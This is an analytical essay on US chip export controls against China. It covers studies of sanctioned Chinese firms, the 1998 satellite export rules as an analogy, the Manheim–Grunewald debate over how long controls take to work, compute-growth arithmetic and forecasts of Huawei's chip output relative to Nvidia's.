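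The first group's purchases of restricted goods, by value, fell by nearly 90 per cent from the United States and by 55 per cent from the whole world, so other countries replaced only part of the lost American supply. Spending on research rose by 49 per cent and patent applications by 41 per cent. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in those technologies, but they started from very few. The increase of 0.07 applications per firm implies a rise from about two to nine a year for every hundred firms.

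This is the best evidence for the critics' claim, because the dropped products make a natural comparison group. However, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant when Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a closely similar one, though the increase in patents remained. The affected firms' sales fell slightly, and the study does not establish whether the patents made anyone more productive.

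More recent restrictions have done listed firms more obvious harm. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, studied the accounts of 149 firms that the US added to its Entity List. Compared with similar firms, their revenue fell by an average of 58 per cent, their staff by 33 per cent and their assets by 36 per cent. The damage grew over five years, and electronics and computer firms lost revenue fastest. The listed firms did not come noticeably closer to insolvency, but the sample includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after listing, so it leaves out any that quickly went bankrupt. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, and they caution that their results don't cover innovation or the rules on particular chips.

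*U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that listing raised manufacturers' research intensity by 16.58 per cent the following year, but this doesn't necessarily mean they did more research. Researchers usually measure intensity as research spending divided by revenue, so if a firm's revenue falls by a third and its research spending stays the same, its intensity rises by half.

Measuring total spending avoids that problem, but the results conflict. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* finds that companies traded on China's stock exchanges spent more on research and applied for more patents after they were added to the Entity List. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched sanctioned firms with similar ones from 2015 to 2022 and found no increase in research spending or research intensity.

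The studies agree more about the Chinese firms that can replace American suppliers. Han, Jiang and Mei find that American sanctions hurt the targeted firms and their customers, while the targeted firms' suppliers become more productive and more innovative. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* finds that when a customer was listed, the shares of its Chinese suppliers rose by about 3.5 per cent relative to the market, and those of its American suppliers fell by about 3 per cent. State-owned firms led the growth in patents, whereas private firms had led it in 2007, which suggests that the state has since taken a larger part in replacing imports.

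Export controls should both help and hurt Huawei. A ban on Nvidia's chips should help it by removing a competitor from the Chinese market. Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment should hurt it, because it buys memory and SMIC's wafers, but help the Chinese suppliers CXMT, Naura and AMEC. A government that wanted above all to hold back Huawei would restrict memory and equipment but let Nvidia sell its chips freely. Washington has restricted both Nvidia's chips and these inputs since 2022, so the average effect of past controls is a poor guide to the net effect on Huawei.

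More patents don't necessarily mean better chips, either. *How Does "Decoupling" Affect Firm Performance and Innovation in China*, a summary by researchers at Stanford's SCCEI, reports that an earlier draft of the study by Han and colleagues linked technological separation from the United States to more Chinese patents at first and lower productivity two to three years later. The summary attributes the decline to the cost of "reinventing the wheel". *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) finds that Chinese patent applications in the United States fell by 9 to 40 per cent relative to a control group. It suggests that a shrinking American market gave Chinese technology companies less reason to innovate.

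### The satellites without American parts

Critics often cite what happened to American satellite makers after 1998. Congress had learned that two of them had helped Chinese engineers work out why their rockets kept failing, so it moved commercial satellites and their parts onto the list of munitions controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A foreign company that built a satellite with even one listed American part then needed the US government's permission to export it.

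The French-led manufacturer that became Thales Alenia Space redesigned one of its satellite models without parts restricted by the US arms export rules, known as ITAR, and sold it as "ITAR-free". Chinese rockets launched several of these satellites from 2005. American manufacturers lost much of their world market share, but it is hard to say how much the rules contributed, because orders collapsed after the telecoms bust of the early 2000s. In early 2013 a new law allowed the president to relax the rules for most buyers but kept the ban on China.

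European firms gained from rules that bound only American companies. This is the part of the story that applies to chip controls, because ASML gained in the same way when Washington restricted American toolmakers first. That is a reason to get allies to agree before imposing a control, and one reason the Match Act begins with negotiations.

The rest of the comparison with satellites is weak. Europe already made complete satellites in the 1990s and only had to replace some components, whereas no company outside the reach of American rules can replace TSMC's factories or ASML's EUV machines. Even the satellites turned out to be less independent than advertised. An American supplier had wrongly classified some of their parts, and Thales Alenia dropped the line after the State Department investigated.

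The US satellite export rules passed in 1998 mainly benefited European companies, whereas critics of the chip controls worry that Chinese companies will gain. The satellite rules set China back for a time. Chinese rockets went nearly six years without launching a Western-built commercial satellite, and they never regained their American business. China went on to build its own communications satellites, but it had been working on those before 1998.

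The satellite rules did most of their commercial damage outside China, because they covered every foreign buyer. A Canadian or French operator with no Chinese connections could avoid months of paperwork by choosing a satellite without American parts. The chip rules initially covered far fewer countries, but the AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences almost everywhere, and the November 2026 rule applies to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere. An operator there might well prefer chips that need no American licence, but Huawei would first have to make more of them than China needs.

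## How the effect changes over two, five and ten years

A ban on chips can leave a Chinese company short of them within months, while any boost it gives to China's own chip industry may take a decade to matter. Whether the controls pass the third test of the policy, producing a lasting lead, therefore depends on how long the lead has to last. Most people in this debate think it has to last until powerful AI arrives. David Manheim argued in a 2025 post that chip policy does little good whether powerful AI arrives soon or much later.

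### Manheim's dilemma

Manheim argued that if AI transforms the world within a few years, it will run on chips that companies have already made or planned. Policies to build factories and power stations matter over the next decade, but not before 2028. If AI instead adds one to five percentage points a year to economic growth by 2030, companies everywhere will be using it long before faster growth gives any country a decisive advantage. A slower transformation also gives China time to catch up, and Manheim expected Chinese investment to overwhelm Western production if the transformation came after 2035.

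Short timelines limit a government's influence over chip production much more than its influence over chip sales. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and needed about five years to produce chips there, so a government that wants more factories by 2028 is too late. But a licensing official can stop a shipment within a week, so even if the chips that will matter are already on order, the government can still influence who receives them.

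### How long each control takes to work

Erich Grunewald answered Manheim by estimating separately when each type of control would take effect. He estimated that a company needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. A chip ban imposed in 2025 should therefore affect the development of Chinese models from about 2027, and limit how much China can run existing models sooner. New controls on chipmaking equipment would reduce Chinese chip output in the late 2020s and affect models a year or two later, around 2030. He expected controls on memory and chip-design software to take effect somewhere between those dates.

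Experience so far roughly fits these delays. Official H20 sales stopped in April 2025, and Epoch AI found that within a year Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of computing power, at least by the chips' rated speed. The memory controls of December 2024 took longer to have an effect because Chinese companies had built up a stockpile. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026 (*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, 2026). China has been unable to buy EUV lithography machines since 2019, and Grunewald thought the effect on SMIC was apparent by 2023.

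By the same estimate, a chip ban that began in December 2026 would affect Chinese models from about the end of 2028, and new equipment controls from about the end of 2031. A ban on servicing machines already in Chinese factories could work sooner.

Manheim accepted Grunewald's timings and agreed with another commenter, Peter, that he had presented a range of dates as a choice between two. But he argued that equipment controls that start to work in 2030 are no use to someone who expects AI to be transforming the world by then. He was right, but his argument doesn't apply to chip controls, which work sooner.

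Manheim and Grunewald disagreed about how long the controls would keep working. Manheim thought that heavy Chinese investment could overcome the technical barriers within a decade. Grunewald replied that SMEE, a Chinese company founded 23 years earlier to make lithography machines, had still not produced an immersion machine, let alone an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) one. He expected controls to affect China's access to compute well into the 2030s, and perhaps the 2040s. CSIS cites reports that Huawei was testing an EUV prototype and aimed for volume production by 2027. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines until after 2030.

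### Why a chip ban works quickly and wears off quickly

At the 2.5-fold annual growth in new computing power that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports, most of the world's AI compute is always less than a year old. If annual sales grow by a factor of g, and this year's sales are 1, last year's were 1/g, the year before's were 1/g², and so on. All the sales together add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 1/g), so

this year's share of all compute ever sold = 1 − 1/g

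When g is 2.5, the share is 60 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was new by the end of the year. New compute grew 2.7-fold, for which the formula gives 63 per cent. The true share was a little higher because sales had grown faster in 2023, which left fewer old chips than the formula assumes. The formula also counts chips that owners have retired, but removing those would only raise the share of new ones.

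Suppose a country's stock of compute grows at the same rate as the world's, and then all its supplies stop. After one year it has 40 per cent of the compute it would otherwise have had, after two years 16 per cent, and after three about 6 per cent. Lifting a ban closes the gap at the same rate. A country that starts with nothing and regains full access has 60 per cent of the stock it would have had without the ban within a year, and 84 per cent within two.

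China has never been cut off completely, so the effect on it is smaller. If it holds 10 per cent of the world's compute and its share of new chips falls to 5 per cent, its share of the total drops to 7 per cent after a year and 5.8 per cent after two. Conversely, McGuire calculated that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could produce domestically in any year until at least 2028 or 2029.

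These results depend on how fast sales grow. Epoch AI also estimates that total capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a period that includes the surge after ChatGPT's release. The newest year's share would be 70 per cent if sales grew at that rate, and 33 per cent if growth slowed to 1.5-fold. At the slower rate, a ban would take much longer to have a serious effect. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has been slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth will almost certainly slow within ten years, since 2.5-fold growth for a decade would multiply annual sales more than 9,000 times.

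If the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year for five years, all the AI chips in existence at the end of 2026 will provide about 1 per cent of the total at the end of 2031. Selling China an H200 in 2026, or refusing to, therefore has little direct effect on an American lead in 2031. The sale can still affect that lead indirectly, through the models, software and revenue that come from it.

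### When Chinese output could catch up

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Nvidia supplies somewhat over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, so Huawei's output is roughly 2 per cent of the American total, or one-fiftieth. If each side's output grows by a constant factor every year,

years until outputs are equal = ln 50 ÷ ln (Chinese growth factor ÷ American growth factor)

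If China's output grows fivefold a year and America's 2.5-fold, China's output doubles relative to America's every year and catches up after about 5.6 years, in 2032. The growth rates matter far more than the starting point, since starting at 4 per cent of America's output saves only a year.

| Chinese growth per year | American growth per year | Years to catch up from 2 per cent | Evidence for the Chinese rate |
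|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.5-fold | 5.6 | One year's planned growth in memory production |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 8.3 | An optimistic scenario for 2028 to 2030 |
| 2.9-fold | 2.1-fold | About 12 | Forecast for 2026 to 2028 with Chinese memory only |
| 2.2-fold | 2.5-fold | Never | Huawei's estimated growth from 2024 to 2026 |
| 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold | About 10 | The same, with an assumed American slowdown |

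The 2.2-fold rate has the most evidence. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei sold about 45,000 H100-equivalents in each of the first three quarters of 2024. If the fourth was similar, Huawei's output grew almost fivefold over the next two years, or 2.2-fold a year. Even that pace relied on foreign parts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Half will use a slower kind of memory, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

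Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. If the gap kept halving every two years, Huawei would need about 15 years to catch up. That is longer than the 12 years in the table because Huawei would start at only half of one per cent of Nvidia's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, its output would rise to only 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

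The evidence supports fivefold growth for only one year. CXMT, China's main HBM maker, is expected to increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, and then to less than double that number in each of the next two years. Processor production is another limit. SemiAnalysis conservatively expected SMIC's advanced capacity to grow by about a third a year, from 45,000 wafers a month in late 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. Huawei could grow faster than that for a while by taking a larger share of SMIC's wafers, and it is building its own factories.

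In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which implies that its output grows about fourfold a year after 2028. Huawei's 2030 output would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028. To reach parity by 2032, China would have to increase its chip output twice as fast as the United States for more than five years, and none of the estimates supports that.

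China may not need overall parity with America if it can give one laboratory enough chips to match the best American laboratories. It still has far to go with its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 141,000 in early 2028. Epoch AI puts the site's capacity at 7 per cent of the largest American site's. But CSIS warns that China might hide large clusters in places that already use a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, so outsiders may not know about the biggest ones.

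### Which controls matter when

The table gives a rough picture of three periods, counted from the end of 2026.

| | Up to two years | Two to five years | Five to ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scarce chips are | Nearly absolute at first, easing as new factories open | Relative worldwide, still severe in China | Relative worldwide; in China it depends on its own tools |
| Controls that matter most | Chip sales, renting and memory | Memory, then lithography | Lithography and other chipmaking equipment |
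| Main leak | Smuggled chips and hidden renting | Smuggled memory and chips made abroad for front companies | Chinese-made tools and stacking equipment the rules don't cover |
| Main cost | Lost sales and retaliation over rare earths | Loss of the Chinese market | A stronger Chinese chip industry and less cooperation |

Around 2028, the main limit on Huawei is likely to shift from the supply of memory to the speed of its processors. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and does 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte. It expects the memory advantage to fall to 11 times by 2028 and the advantage in computing per gigabyte to rise to nine times. As CXMT expands, the memory controls will matter less than they do now, while the lack of EUV machines will matter more because it keeps Huawei's processors slow.

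Huawei hopes to get around this by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding. It plans to do this first in its phone chips, and in its AI chips from 2030. American export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, so a measure aimed only at lithography could miss China's most promising alternative. But stacking large, hot AI chips is much harder than stacking phone chips. Nvidia is also expected to start stacking in 2028, with denser circuits than Huawei can make.

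### What people expect from AI

Beliefs about when powerful AI will arrive explain much of the disagreement over policy. ICLE, an American research centre for law and economics, contrasts Dario Amodei, who expects transformative AI within two or three years, with Ben Thompson, a technology analyst who doubts the controls can work in the long term. If Amodei is right, denying China chips now would limit how much advanced AI it could run, even if it copied the best models. If transformative AI takes ten years or more, China will probably develop its own chipmaking, and the United States will have given up a large market for a temporary advantage.

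The growth calculation supports this division for chips. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, chips sold by the end of 2026 will still provide 16 per cent of it at the end of 2028, but almost none in 2036. By then, factories, software and loyal customers will matter more than who bought which chips in 2026. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2036 therefore has less reason to ban chip sales, but strong reason to support controls on chipmaking equipment, because a lithography machine sold in 2027 may still be making chips in 2036.

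Beijing's limits on American chips weaken the case for selling them to China to keep market share. Bernstein forecasts that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent, Tom's Hardware reports, partly because Beijing wants domestic suppliers to meet up to 80 per cent of demand.

Supporters of selling chips to China have a better argument when it comes to software. Huawei's software is hard to use. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but went back to Nvidia's after Huawei's own engineers could not get a training run to finish. Chinese developers left with no alternative by the controls find the software's faults and help Huawei fix them. Epoch AI thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, but says the process has barely begun. Developers could keep using the improved software long after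 today's chips are obsolete.

The case for denial on short timelines can fail too, most clearly if powerful AI arrives before a new ban can affect training. It also depends on the lead outlasting the chips that produced it. Peter argued that an advantage of two or three years could be decisive even without a sudden leap in AI, because better AI would help its owners design better chips, write more efficient software and cool data centres more cheaply. According to CSIS, strategic planners hold a stronger view, that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will dominate for a century. If either view is right, controls that work for only a few years could still secure a lasting lead.

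So far the American lead doesn't seem to be compounding. Chinese models were about as far behind in late 2026 as they had been on average from 2023 to 2025. This is weak evidence that the lead won't compound later, because copying from American models may have kept the gap from widening, and Peter's argument applies most strongly once AI does much of the research.

Manheim also objects that the fastest scenarios are the ones in which governments most need to cooperate. He thinks that if AI systems might escape human control within a few years, fighting over hardware does more harm than good. Supporters of export controls can reply that a comfortable lead gives a country room to slow down for safety. However, a country that is far behind has little reason to sign an agreement that keeps it behind.

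Chip sales could be useful in such a negotiation because they would be worth a lot to China within a year, and if China broke the agreement, the United States could end them and hurt China almost as fast. Chipmaking machines are much riskier to offer, since China could go on using them for years after an agreement collapsed.
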